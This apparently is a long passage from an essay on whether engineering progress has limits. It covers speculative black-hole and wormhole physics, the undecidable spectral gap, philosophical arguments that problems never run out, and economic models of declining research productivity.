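People who expect further leaps in engineering often mention black holes or the manipulation of space and time. These proposals differ greatly in how well known theory supports them:

| Proposal | Status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Power from a spinning black hole** | Permitted by known theory | Getting to one, since the nearest known black hole is over 1,500 light years away |
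| **Power from the radiation of a tiny black hole** | Speculative | Nobody has observed the radiation or knows how to make the black hole |
| **Making a black hole by focusing light** | Excluded at almost every size | The light turns into particles that escape |
| **A wormhole that people could travel through** | Speculative | It needs a large amount of negative energy |
| **A warp drive made of ordinary matter** | Excluded for nearly all published designs | Some observers would measure negative energy |

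A spinning black hole drags the space around it, and in 1969 Roger Penrose described how to extract energy from the spin. You throw an object into the region just outside the black hole, against the direction of spin, so that it splits in two. If one half falls in with negative energy, the other can fly out with more energy than the whole object had at the start, and the black hole slows down. Pinochet (2025), in *Rotating black holes*, derives the most energy that could be extracted. The surface area of a black hole can never shrink. A black hole that isn't spinning has an area proportional to the square of its mass, and one spinning as fast as possible has half the area of a non-spinning one with the same mass. If its mass falls from M to m as it stops, m² must therefore be at least M²/2. So m is at least 0.71M, and at most 29% of the original mass can become usable energy. For a black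 hole ten times as heavy as the sun, that could match the sun's output for about 40 trillion years.

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that very small black holes should give off radiation. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) includes a proposal that advanced civilisations will build such black holes and use them to turn matter into energy. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) says more cautiously that the laws of physics seem to allow this. The caution is needed because physicists do not yet have a full theory of quantum gravity, so they can calculate the radiation only approximately.

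One suggested way of making a small black hole is to focus enough light on one spot. In *No black holes from light*, Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024) calculate that this fails for black holes with a radius between 10⁻²⁹ metres and 100,000 kilometres. Long before a black hole could form, the light would create electrons and their antiparticles, which would carry the energy away. Overcoming this loss in a laboratory would take about 10⁸³ watts per square metre, and the strongest lasers reach 10²⁷. *Quantization of charged fields in the presence of intense electromagnetic fields* (2025) states the conclusion a little less strongly, calling the formation of black holes from light "highly implausible" in the present-day universe.

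Wormholes and warp drives have a different problem because they need negative energy. The gravity of ordinary matter pulls light rays together, but a wormhole has to spread them apart, which only negative energy can do. Quantum theory allows some, but *Constraints on Reversing the Thermodynamic Arrow of Time from Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2025) describes a strict limit. Doubling how long the negative energy lasts cuts its maximum intensity to a sixteenth. A wormhole would therefore have to be extraordinarily small, or its builders would need an enormous amount of negative energy and extreme precision. *Local Expansion Mechanisms for Quantum-Scale Wormholes* (2025) cites a suggestion that an advanced civilisation might find a tiny wormhole and enlarge it. Whether any realistic wormhole could exist is still an open question, according to *Obstructions to Traversable Wormholes in Einstein-Dirac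 Theory* (2026).

A warp drive would carry a ship in a bubble of distorted space. Several articles claimed that one could work with positive energy alone. Santiago, Schuster and Visser found in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* (2021) that those articles had checked only the energy that one group of observers would measure, and that observers moving differently would measure negative energy. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) still treats negative energy as a central obstacle.

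None of these proposals is a good example of engineering from undiscovered laws. Black hole power relies on general relativity, a theory from 1915. It would not contradict Carroll's argument, because he leaves very strong gravity out of the everyday range.

### Knowing the laws without knowing their consequences

Even if Carroll is right, engineers may have a great deal left to discover, because people can know the laws without knowing everything they make possible. In his 1972 article "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that you could work out the rest from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways you would not guess from a few, so chemistry, biology and the study of materials each need ideas of their own.

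Superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance, are a good example. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911. By about 1930 physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it, but nobody did until 1957. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducts at a higher temperature than most experts had thought possible. Related ceramics work above −196°C, so cheap liquid nitrogen can cool them. Physicists still don't agree on why these ceramics superconduct, although hardly anyone thinks the explanation needs a new force.

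The difficulty is partly computational. Describing 300 particles that can each be in two states can take up to 2³⁰⁰ numbers in quantum theory, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, and finding a good one takes insight. This makes emergence, the appearance of new behaviour in large systems, a better source of further levels than undiscovered particles. But the levels could still end if we run out of useful materials to discover.

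### The spectral gap

Some questions about materials cannot be answered by any general method. A material's spectral gap is the extra energy needed to move it from its lowest energy state to the next one up. In a gapped material, the gap stays above some fixed value however large the sample is. In a gapless one, the possible energies of a very large sample form a continuous range starting at the lowest. Whether a material is gapped or gapless affects much of its behavior near absolute zero.

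Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no program can determine, for every possible material, whether it is gapped or gapless. They modelled a material as a flat grid of particles, where each particle affects only its neighbours and the same rules apply everywhere. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about such a grid.

1. Take a Turing machine that can run any program, and write the program as a number. Build the digits of that number into the forces between neighbouring particles.
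2. Choose the forces so that the lowest-energy state contains every step of the computation at once. Quantum theory allows this, because one state can be a combination of many others.
3. Add a small amount of energy if the machine stops. In a large sample, the effect of a single machine would fade away. To prevent this, cover the grid with a pattern of tiles that contains squares of ever larger sizes, and run a copy of the machine along one edge of each square. If the program stops, every large enough square adds some energy, and the total grows without limit. If it never stops, the lowest energy stays just below zero.
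4. Combine this system with a gapless one, and add a single state with an energy of exactly zero. If the program stops, the extra energy lifts all the gapless states far above zero, which leaves a gap. If it never stops, they stay at the bottom and there is no gap.
5. A program that could always detect the gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof also implies that, for some of these grids, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether there is a gap. Testing samples can also mislead, because a grid may look gapless at every size you try, then suddenly develop a gap at a larger size that no general method can predict.

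But the result concerns infinitely large grids, and engineers work with finite pieces that they can measure. Cubitt and colleagues describe their materials as highly artificial, with a huge number of possible states for each particle. The effect may also be fragile. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that an extra force, however weak, can make the question answerable for every material in a later version of the proof, which covers particles in a line. It is unclear whether anything similar works for the flat grid. So although there is no general method for finding the gap, there is no evidence yet that any useful material is one of the hard cases.

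### Gödel's theorem and the laws of physics

Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that physics can never end. Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules that a computer could list, and that is powerful enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. Dyson argued in 2004 that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules of mathematics, so they must leave some questions unanswered too. In a 2002 lecture, Hawking compared physical theories to the self-referring statements in Gödel's proof, because physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe. He had once hoped for a final theory, but by then he doubted that there was one and was glad that the search would go on.

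These arguments don't show that there are more laws of physics to find, because Gödel's theorem only limits what you can prove from a given set of rules. The Game of Life has a complete set of rules that fits in a few lines, yet no program can answer every question about what its patterns will eventually do. Physics could be the same, with a short final list of laws and endless questions about their consequences. Dyson's conclusion is reasonable if "physics" includes all those consequences, but many of them would be useless to engineers, and some of the rest would be impossible to work out at any level of ability.

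### Observations that would count

A new force that engineers could use at low energy would be the strongest evidence against the view that physicists already know all the laws that matter to machines. It would mean that effective field theory or decades of experiments were badly wrong, and we would have much less reason to trust the other limits. A stable particle that could release energy from ordinary matter would be almost as strong evidence. Either discovery would probably add at least one level, but neither would show that the levels never end.

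An unexplained effect in ordinary matter, as the warmth of radium once was, would also be important if several laboratories could reproduce it. A small disagreement between a measurement and a prediction is much less important. In 2021 Fermilab reported that a particle called the muon was slightly more magnetic than theory predicted, but by 2025 better calculations had removed most of the disagreement.

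Null results are weak evidence that few levels remain. Suppose the chance of someone finding a usable new force in the next fifty years is 10% if many levels remain and 1% if few do. Finding one would multiply the odds in favour of many levels by ten. Fifty years without one would lower those odds by only 9%, because that result was likely in either case. Hossenfelder argues that a lack of progress can never establish a fundamental limit, since people may simply be missing an idea or some data. I agree that it can't prove a limit, but a long enough series of failures is still weak evidence for one.

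Precise experiments at low energy are more informative than colliders on this question, because they test the conditions in which most machines work. If physicists found nothing with a larger collider, they would mostly rule out particles that engineers could not have used anyway. For the same reason, finding another heavy, short-lived particle would be a major advance in physics but would hardly affect the argument about engineering. For example, no machine yet uses the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012.

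None of these experiments would show how many useful consequences of the known laws are left to find. The best evidence on that would come from materials. If computers could reliably predict how any combination of atoms behaves, and a very wide search found only slightly better versions of materials we already have, that would be strong evidence that few levels remain in that field. A superconductor that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure would be modest evidence against that, and stronger evidence if it led to kinds of machines that nobody had planned.

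## Arguments that worthwhile problems never run out

The known laws of physics leave a great many problems unsolved, but that doesn't show that the supply of worthwhile ones is endless. Some philosophers and scientists think it is, because of how knowledge grows. Their arguments mostly fit one pattern:

1. Every solution raises new problems.
2. Some of the new problems are worth solving.
3. Old methods cannot solve all of those.
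4. Minds can find new methods that do.

If all four premises hold at every stage of a civilisation's progress, worthwhile problems that need new ideas never run out. A few centuries of rapid science can only show that the premises have held so far.

Even then, the conclusion is weaker than the infinite staircase view, because a new idea doesn't always require greater ability. Suitcases with wheels became common only in the 1970s, although people had had wheels and luggage for thousands of years and didn't need to become cleverer to combine them.

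Four authors supply most of the case: Deutsch, Hänni, Yudkowsky and Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh. They defend different premises:

| | New problems arise | Some are worth solving | They need new methods | Minds can solve them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deutsch** | Argues that every theory contains mistakes | Mostly assumes it | Argues that progress takes new explanations | Argues that only physical law limits what people can achieve |
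| **Rescher** | Argues that answers create questions | Argues that later discoveries can be as important as earlier ones | Argues that new questions need new concepts | Assumes it, at a rising cost |
| **Hänni** | Asserts it for mathematics and extends it to technology | Includes it in the definition of an infinite endeavour | Argues that no fixed way of thinking gets far | Assumes it |
| **Yudkowsky** | Argues from the Busy Beaver problem | Argues that solving them is enjoyable | Argues from the Busy Beaver problem | Expects minds to grow |

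### Deutsch on problems and knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, Eliason collects passages that give Deutsch's argument for endless progress. Deutsch thinks problems are inevitable because even our best theories contain mistakes. When two theories contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, because reality can't contradict itself. Someone then has to find a better theory, which will contain mistakes of its own.

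Deutsch also argues that problems are soluble. He argues that either a law of nature forbids a physical change, or someone with the right knowledge could achieve it. He reasons that if a change stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and so a law or a consequence of one.

The argument depends on what "soluble" means. Deutsch calls a problem soluble if the right knowledge would solve it, which leaves open whether anyone could get that knowledge. You could open a safe with a 77-digit combination in a minute if you knew the combination, but finding it by trying a trillion combinations a second would take about 10⁵⁷ years. Deutsch says in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with Horgan, that only the laws of physics can ultimately prevent people from creating knowledge. Even if that is true, those laws include limits on time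 and energy, and those limits could put a lot of knowledge out of reach.

The argument is weakest on whether the problems stay worthwhile. Theories could always need corrections, but the corrections could become too small to matter. Einstein corrected Newton, but engineers still design bridges with Newton's laws. Small corrections can be useful, though, since satellite navigation would drift by about ten kilometres a day without Einstein's. Deutsch told Horgan he guesses that deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems, but deeper problems may not be more useful ones.

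### Rescher on questions and their cost

*The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012) starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that every answer raises further questions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he thinks this happens because each answer supplies something that at least one new question presupposes. For example, you can't ask for the half-life of californium until you know that there are elements and that some of them decay. An ancient swordsmith could not have wondered how well a sword conducted electricity.

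The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that later discoveries matter less. He pointed out in the 1870s that William Wollaston had made great discoveries in chemistry with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer match them. On this view, science is like exploring the Earth, where people find the continents first, then the islands, and eventually there are only rocks left to find.

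Rescher replies that the most important advances change the whole framework instead of filling gaps in it. Peirce's forecast was premature, since radioactivity, quantum theory and the structure of DNA were all still to come. But that doesn't show that the same forecast will always be wrong.

Rescher adds that nobody could recognise the end of science. Geologists can estimate how much undiscovered oil there is because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how much remains to be known. A civilisation might have answered every question it could think of only because it lacked the concepts to ask better ones, and its technology might satisfy its every wish only because its wishes were modest. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that science or technology is complete, but it doesn't show that completion is impossible.

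Rescher also thinks that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the information people collect. If gaining one more unit of knowledge takes ten times as much information as people have now, gaining two takes a hundred times as much. He thinks this happens because scientists make the easy observations first and then need ever more powerful instruments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who credits Rescher with a version of this law, treats it as a good first approximation to how research works.

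Under the logarithmic law, knowledge could grow forever if resources did, because a logarithm has no ceiling. Limited resources would limit knowledge too. If each unit of knowledge took ten times as much research effort as the one before, a civilisation that could increase its effort by a factor of at most 10³⁰ would gain about thirty more units. Whether that counts as a few levels depends on whether a unit is as important as electricity or as minor as a better light bulb.

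### Hänni's infinite endeavours

Hänni calls an endeavour infinite if more of importance always remains than people have achieved so far. What remains must also be new and challenging, so pressing a button every morning for ever does not count. A series of discoveries worth 1, ½, ¼ and so on does not count either, because their total value is finite.

Hänni's argument that mathematics, thinking and technology are all infinite if any of them is goes in a circle:

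1. If mathematics is infinite, so is working out how to do it, because mathematicians progress largely by inventing new tools for thought.
2. Mathematical thinking is not a separate kind of thinking, so working out how to think in general is infinite too.
3. Tools for thinking, such as writing and algebraic notation, are technologies. Technology is therefore infinite.
4. Inventions resemble mathematical objects and depend on them, so if technology is infinite, mathematics is too.

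The circle needs a starting point, and Hänni mostly asserts that mathematics is infinite, on the grounds that far more seems to remain than mathematicians have understood. The third step is a bigger problem for anyone interested in machines. By this argument, technology would be endless if mathematicians kept inventing better notation for proving theorems, even if engineers had already built their last new kind of machine.

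Hänni also claims that no fixed way of thinking could keep up, so a system that gets far in mathematics will have to keep reinventing how it thinks. One objection is that a short, unchanging computer program could produce all this reinvention, just as unchanging physical laws produced human mathematicians. Hänni replies that such a system doesn't really have a fixed way of thinking, because understanding the program would not tell you how the system thinks later on. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test.

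In a more cautious version, an endeavour is "practically infinite" if more of importance will always remain than anyone could ever achieve in this universe. That could be true even if the total were finite, as long as nobody could get halfway. People can then treat the endeavour as endless.

### Whether interesting problems run out

Yudkowsky approaches the question by asking whether people who lived for millions of years would get bored. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer, a man who lives as a computer program, has written hundreds of comic operas and contributed to higher mathematics. He now carves table legs and has finished 162,329.

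In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky accepts that learning uses up the problems you can learn from. You can learn general ideas from your first Rubik's Cube, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, but you learn much less from the second. A cleverer mind generalises faster, so it gets tired of cubes sooner. But learning also brings other problems within reach. A chimpanzee can't get started on the cube or on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, while a person who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory.

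An earlier essay, *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), claims that each step up in intelligence opens a larger space of new problems than the one it closes. Its evidence is a single step, from apes to humans, which is very little to extrapolate from, and Yudkowsky admits to having no mathematical proof that the pattern continues.

The Busy Beaver problem is the best support for the claim that new insights never run out, because no fixed method can find all its answers. Yudkowsky calls it suggestive, not conclusive. One reader of *Complex Novelty* asks what use it would be to solve the problem for 254 states, and another sees little difference between solving random mathematical problems and carving table legs. These objections are good if "worthwhile" means useful, but weaker against Yudkowsky's own aim, because a problem can be worth solving for pleasure even if nobody needs the answer.

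Bostrom discusses a similar worry in *Deep Utopia*. He separates the feeling of boredom, which advanced technology could remove, from the question of whether anything interesting is left. The most profound discoveries may be limited in number. People can discover natural selection only once, and most later findings about evolution are smaller. Individual lives follow a similar pattern, since a baby learns that objects still exist when they are out of sight, and few adults ever learn anything so fundamental. Endless details would remain, so whether interesting discoveries run out depends on how important a discovery has to be to count as interesting.

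Yudkowsky answers that any list of known deep insights will be finite, so a finite list doesn't show that there are no more to find. That's right, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many either.

### The claim that fundamental science is ending

Stent expected progress to end for different reasons in different fields. The biologist Max Delbrück, who reviewed Stent's book alongside Dickerson, reports that Stent saw few deep problems left in chemistry and biology. Stent thought physics was open-ended but too expensive, and that mathematics was open-ended but might be too hard for human brains. He also expected research to become less useful as people overcame hunger, cold and disease.

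Dickerson objects that Stent contradicts himself by claiming that chemistry will end because its subject is finite and physics will end because its subject is infinite. These claims are less inconsistent than they sound, because the argument for endless progress needs all four premises. It can fail in one field because the problems run out and in another because people lack the means to solve them.

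Dickerson's better reply is that progress can continue in a form that the old measure misses. The first farmers tamed sheep, cattle, horses and many other species, and people added relatively few in the following ten thousand years. Anyone who measured progress by the number of tamed species would have concluded that it had stopped. Meanwhile, spare food allowed some people to become full-time craftsmen, which led to cities, writing and metalwork. But Dickerson also notes that most people in 1700 still lived as peasants, in ways that an early farmer would have recognised, so long slow periods are normal too.

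Horgan argues that rapid progress is a fluke of the last few centuries that people mistake for a permanent condition. He accepts that answers always raise new questions, but thinks nearly all the new ones are either answerable questions about details or profound questions that can't be answered, such as why the Big Bang happened.

Even if Horgan is right, details can be very useful, as he says himself. One of his examples is which chromosome carries the gene for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs. Biologists found the gene on chromosome 7 in 1989. Thirty years later, US regulators approved a combination of drugs that corrects the faulty protein in most patients. This was a large advance in medicine, even though it didn't change anyone's picture of the universe.

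Horgan's definition of "fundamental" also makes his conclusion easier to reach. He calls a theory more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics and general relativity apply everywhere and always have, so no later theory could count as more fundamental by his definition.

Horgan's claims about applied science are easier to check. In 1997 he thought research on fusion power, ageing and cancer was approaching its limits. Cancer death rates had been roughly flat for decades, but the US rate has since fallen to about a third below its 1991 peak. In 2022 a fusion experiment in California produced more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though far less than the whole facility used. Nobody has yet stopped people from ageing. Horgan was too pessimistic about cancer, but his doubts about fusion and ageing may still prove right.

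In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan (2026) stands by his thesis after thirty years and doubts that AI will lead to genuine scientific breakthroughs. He wrote this in February, and by the end of November AI systems had proved that VP and VNP differ and settled several other old problems. These results count against his doubts about AI, at least in mathematics, but they don't help explain why the universe exists.

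### Whether elegant results run out

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin measures the complexity of a pattern by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million 1s in a row has low complexity, because the program only has to print 1 a million times. Most strings of 1s and 0s have no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So more than 99.9% of n-bit strings have no program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

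*ω*, an essay that builds on Chaitin's work, argues that most fields of science end in a similar way. Researchers use up the short patterns that explain a lot, then find longer ones that explain less, and finally just list cases. The game Connect Four, which two people solved independently in 1988, has a few general strategies and many exceptions. A short proof shows that five colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Four colours are also enough, but every known proof relies on a computer to check a long list of cases.

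The essay's most practical example is antenna design, where engineers have no general theory that tells them the best shape for a given job. For NASA's ST5 satellites, a program that repeatedly altered designs and selected the best ones did better than trained engineers. Its success taught them little about how to design the next antenna, but they could run the program again. If most fields end up like this, new problems may never run out, but people will be able to solve them with a method they already have.

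One reply is that the essay describes what happens within a field, and people can start new fields. Chaitin's work does imply that the total number of short results is limited, since any language has only so many short sentences, but the limit is enormous. A string of 1,000 bits can encode roughly 125 letters, and there are about 10³⁰¹ such strings. Even if only one in 10¹⁵⁰ were an elegant truth, nobody could read them all before the universe ran out of usable energy. The argument depends on how rare elegant truths are, which can't be determined by counting strings.

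New concepts also make long results shorter. Without the word "prime", mathematicians would have to repeat its definition in every theorem about prime numbers. Defining it once saves space thousands of times. A field that looks like a collection of special cases may therefore become simpler once someone finds the right concept, as Rescher would expect. But the special cases may really have nothing simpler behind them, and there is no general way to tell.

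### Whether any problem needs a better kind of mind

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch rejects this as a return to belief in the supernatural. Horgan sides with Rees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, arguing that natural selection shaped our brains for reproduction, not for physics. He adds that most physicists don't really understand quantum mechanics. But they understood it well enough to invent lasers, so technology can advance without complete understanding.

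A related argument for human ability is that people are universal learners, because a person with enough paper can learn to carry out any computation a machine can. Other minds might be faster or have better memories, but they would not be a different kind of mind from a human's, the way a human's is from a bee's.

One objection is that many people never learn calculus, however long they study, so it isn't clear which humans are universal learners. Another is that differences of degree can decide what is possible. A single mistake can ruin a long plan, so someone who makes a mistake in 5% of steps would almost never complete a plan with 1,000 steps. Checking each step would help a great deal, but it takes time.

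If humans are universal learners, that supports the premise that minds can solve the problems they meet, but it also implies that no problem strictly needs a better kind of mind than ours. Deutsch can accept this implication because he expects endless growth in knowledge. Yudkowsky can't, because he holds in *Complex Novelty* that some insights need a larger or better-designed brain and that there is probably no maximum, though he leaves the argument for another occasion.

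### Chess variants, pure mathematics and medicine

Problems can be endless without getting harder. The blog Nintil points out that culture can go on forever because a limited set of plots and characters can be recombined in so many ways. Novelists three thousand years from now won't need more ability than Tolstoy. Endless intellectual problems also need not bring endless practical power, since people might keep finding deeper theorems without being able to build anything new.

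Chess variants fail, or nearly fail, on both counts. You can invent as many as you like by changing the board or the pieces, but they don't necessarily need new methods. In 2017 the program AlphaZero used a single learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and in 2020 researchers used it to explore nine new sets of rules for chess. Much larger boards would be harder, at least in the amount of computation they need. But however good players became, they would gain only by beating each other, and civilisation would be no more powerful.

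Horgan mentions that people who expect endless applied science often compare it to chess, whose few simple rules allow a virtually unlimited number of games. The comparison supports their view less than it seems to, because most of those games are useless variations on each other, and someone who masters chess doesn't need a new kind of ability for each game.

Pure mathematics is a better source of difficult problems, because there are always theorems that need new ideas. Its practical value is less certain. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in the uselessness of number theory, but by the late 1970s it was the basis of a new kind of encryption. Some parts of mathematics may never have a comparable use. For example, the number of even unimodular lattices, a special type of lattice, grows from one in 8 dimensions to two in 16, 24 in 24, and more than 1.16 billion in 32. One of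 the lattices in 24 dimensions is closely related to a code that the Voyager spacecraft used to protect their pictures of Jupiter and Saturn from errors, but most of the billion in 32 dimensions are very unlikely to be as useful.

Medicine is the best of the three cases for the infinite staircase view, because its problems clearly matter and some of them adapt to our solutions. Viruses evolve to escape vaccines, and tumours evolve to resist drugs. But new diseases don't always need new methods. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, though testing it took most of the year. Flu vaccines need updating regularly, and scientists mostly do this without a fundamentally new idea. HIV has been much harder because it changes so fast and hides so well in the body, and researchers have been looking for a vaccine since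 the 1980s.

The benefits of medicine also have a ceiling, since it can't do more for health than keep everyone perfectly well. Keeping them well might take ever greater ability if diseases kept becoming resistant to each cure. But doctors might one day have machines that could recognise and repair any damaged cell, whatever the cause. New diseases would then be like new chess variants, because the same machines could deal with them all.

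## What research productivity reveals about the ideas that remain

Nobody can count the ideas that people haven't had yet, but economists have tried to measure how much research each new idea takes. If good ideas were running out, you would expect that amount to rise. By the usual measure, research has become far less productive since the 1930s. This decline could mean that few levels remain, but it would also happen if there were no end of better ideas.

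### Research as a series of draws

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models each attempt at a better production method as a random draw from a distribution of possible methods. Firms use the best method anyone has drawn so far, just as someone looking for a stronger glue might mix a thousand recipes and sell the best. Only a draw that beats the current best counts as progress, so progress gets harder as the best method improves.

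How much harder it gets to find better ideas depends on the distribution's upper tail, or how common extremely good ideas are. Suppose the quality of each idea is a number drawn from a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, where every value in that range is equally likely and nothing lies above 1. The best of n ideas then has a quality of n/(n + 1) on average.

If the quality of each idea is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is e⁻ˣ. Better ideas are increasingly rare, but quality has no upper limit. The nth idea has a 1 in n chance of beating all the earlier ones, and when it does, it beats the best of them by 1 on average. The average quality of the best of n ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

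In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, every value is at least 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². Extremely good ideas are much more common, and the best of n draws is about √(πn) on average.

| | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average best of 1,000 draws** | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56 |
| **Average best of 1,000,000 draws** | 0.999999 | 14.4 | 1,772 |
| **Average effect of beating the record** | Halves the distance to 1 | Adds 1 | Doubles the record |

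The last 999,000 draws improve the best idea by about 0.1% with the uniform distribution, but make it more than 30 times better with the Pareto distribution. Whether progress has a ceiling therefore depends on the far end of the distribution, the part researchers have sampled least.

To learn about the tail, you have to look at how large the improvements are rather than how many new records there are. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that for any smooth distribution, including one with a ceiling, the next draw has about a 1/n chance of beating the best of the first n. A million draws will therefore set about 14 records on average in each column of the table.

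The size of an improvement depends on the scale, as it did for chess ratings. If x has the exponential distribution above, then 1 − e⁻ˣ has the uniform distribution and e^(x/2) has the Pareto distribution. The same million ideas could therefore appear in all three columns, and whether they have a ceiling depends on which scale measures what people care about.

Kortum's model is about research effort, because all draws are alike and anyone can make one. But a more able researcher might draw from a better distribution, as a chemist who understands molecules does compared with an alchemist mixing powders. A new level would then be a new distribution with better ideas, and the infinite staircase view would be that there is always another one worth reaching. You can't tell whether that's true from the tail of the distribution you already have.

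Kortum designed the model to explain why the number of patents a year and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant in the United States while research employment grew sixfold in forty years. A Pareto distribution would explain this. Suppose the exponent is 2 and the total number of draws for some product grows by 4% a year. The best method then improves by about 2% a year, and someone sets a new record about once every 25 years, however many researchers there are.

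With an exponential distribution, the same growth in draws would add a fixed amount each year, so the percentage growth rate would shrink towards zero. Progress would never stop, but steady percentage growth would need some other source.

### Combining old ideas

One possible source of new ideas is combining existing ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and the wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of m ingredients, there are 2ᵐ possible recipes, which is about a thousand for 10 ingredients, a million for 20 and 10³⁰ for 100.

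Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concludes that people are unlikely to run short of potential ideas, and that growth is limited by their ability to turn those ideas into something usable. But even if ideas can be combined in a huge number of ways, few of the combinations may be good. Jones repeats a story that when the growth economist Paul Romer discussed these huge numbers at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof raised this objection by asking whether most of the combinations were like chicken ice cream.

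Jones combines Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. If researchers have tried every recipe from m ingredients, they have made 2ᵐ draws. If the draws follow an exponential distribution, the best one is about ln(2ᵐ), or 0.69m. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best recipe also improves by 2% a year, so steady growth doesn't require a Pareto tail.

The shape of the tail still matters. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best recipe improves at half the rate at which the number of ingredients grows. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, the tail is so thin that the growing number of combinations adds only a fixed amount to the best recipe's quality each year. If the distribution has a ceiling, more combinations can't exceed it. With the uniform distribution, the best of all 10³⁰ recipes from 100 ingredients would be within about 10⁻³⁰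 of the maximum, 1. Jones's general theorem about steady growth assumes that the distribution has no upper limit, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

Researchers also probably couldn't try all the recipes. Trying every combination of 100 ingredients would take 40 billion years at a trillion a second, and each extra ingredient would double the time. Researchers would have to reject nearly all combinations without trying them, as a cook does with chicken ice cream. They can do this only if they understand why most recipes fail, so ability might matter much more in practice than the number of attempts.

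Jones tests the two models with patents. In Kortum's model the number of patents a year stays constant, while in Jones's it grows exponentially. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Part of this rise may reflect changes in the law, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. The yearly number of these rose more than twentyfold over about a century, though very unevenly. Jones thinks the evidence favours thin tails and many combinations.

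If people set more records and the economy grows no faster, each record must be a smaller percentage improvement. That counts against a Pareto tail. But improvements would also be small in a distribution with a ceiling, so we can't infer from the number of patents whether there is one. If there is a ceiling, a century of fairly steady growth suggests that it wasn't close.

### The fall in research productivity

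The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy's productivity, divided by the number of researchers. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the estimate also reflects spending on equipment.

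A clear example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate barely changed for decades, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the resulting fall in research productivity as 7% a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years.

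Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming, medicine and individual firms. *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns* (Lindsey, 2023) reports their estimate that, across the US economy, research effort rose by about 4% a year between the 1930s and the 2000s while research productivity fell by more than 5% a year. The population grew by a little over 1% a year, so most of the extra effort came from a growing share of workers going into research. That share can't grow forever. If it started at one worker in a hundred and grew by 3% a year, every worker would be a researcher in about 155 years.

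The fall in productivity in these figures is partly a result of measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues treat a doubling from one thousand transistors to two thousand as the same amount of progress as a doubling from one billion to two billion. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. If each doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers, each researcher still adds over 50,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as a researcher did in the early 1970s. Percentages are still probably the better measure for the whole economy, since a billion extra transistors are not a million times as useful as a thousand were.

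Research productivity would also fall in the lottery model, whatever the tail looked like. If each draw counts as one unit of effort, the average percentage gain from one more draw falls a thousandfold between the thousandth draw and the millionth with the Pareto distribution, about 1,900-fold with the exponential one, and about a millionfold with the uniform one, the only one of the three with a ceiling. Both the infinite staircase and few remaining levels views therefore predict falling productivity, as does Rescher's law of rising costs. Only the rate of decline could help to distinguish the two views, and you would need to know how many draws each researcher makes.

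Growth also depends on how good people are at finding ideas. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts the findings of Bloom and colleagues but points out that growth has sped up over the very long run, so people's ability to find ideas must generally have improved faster than ideas got harder to find. The slowdown of the last fifty years is unusual on that timescale, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from that period alone. But the earlier acceleration came with population growth, which may not continue either.

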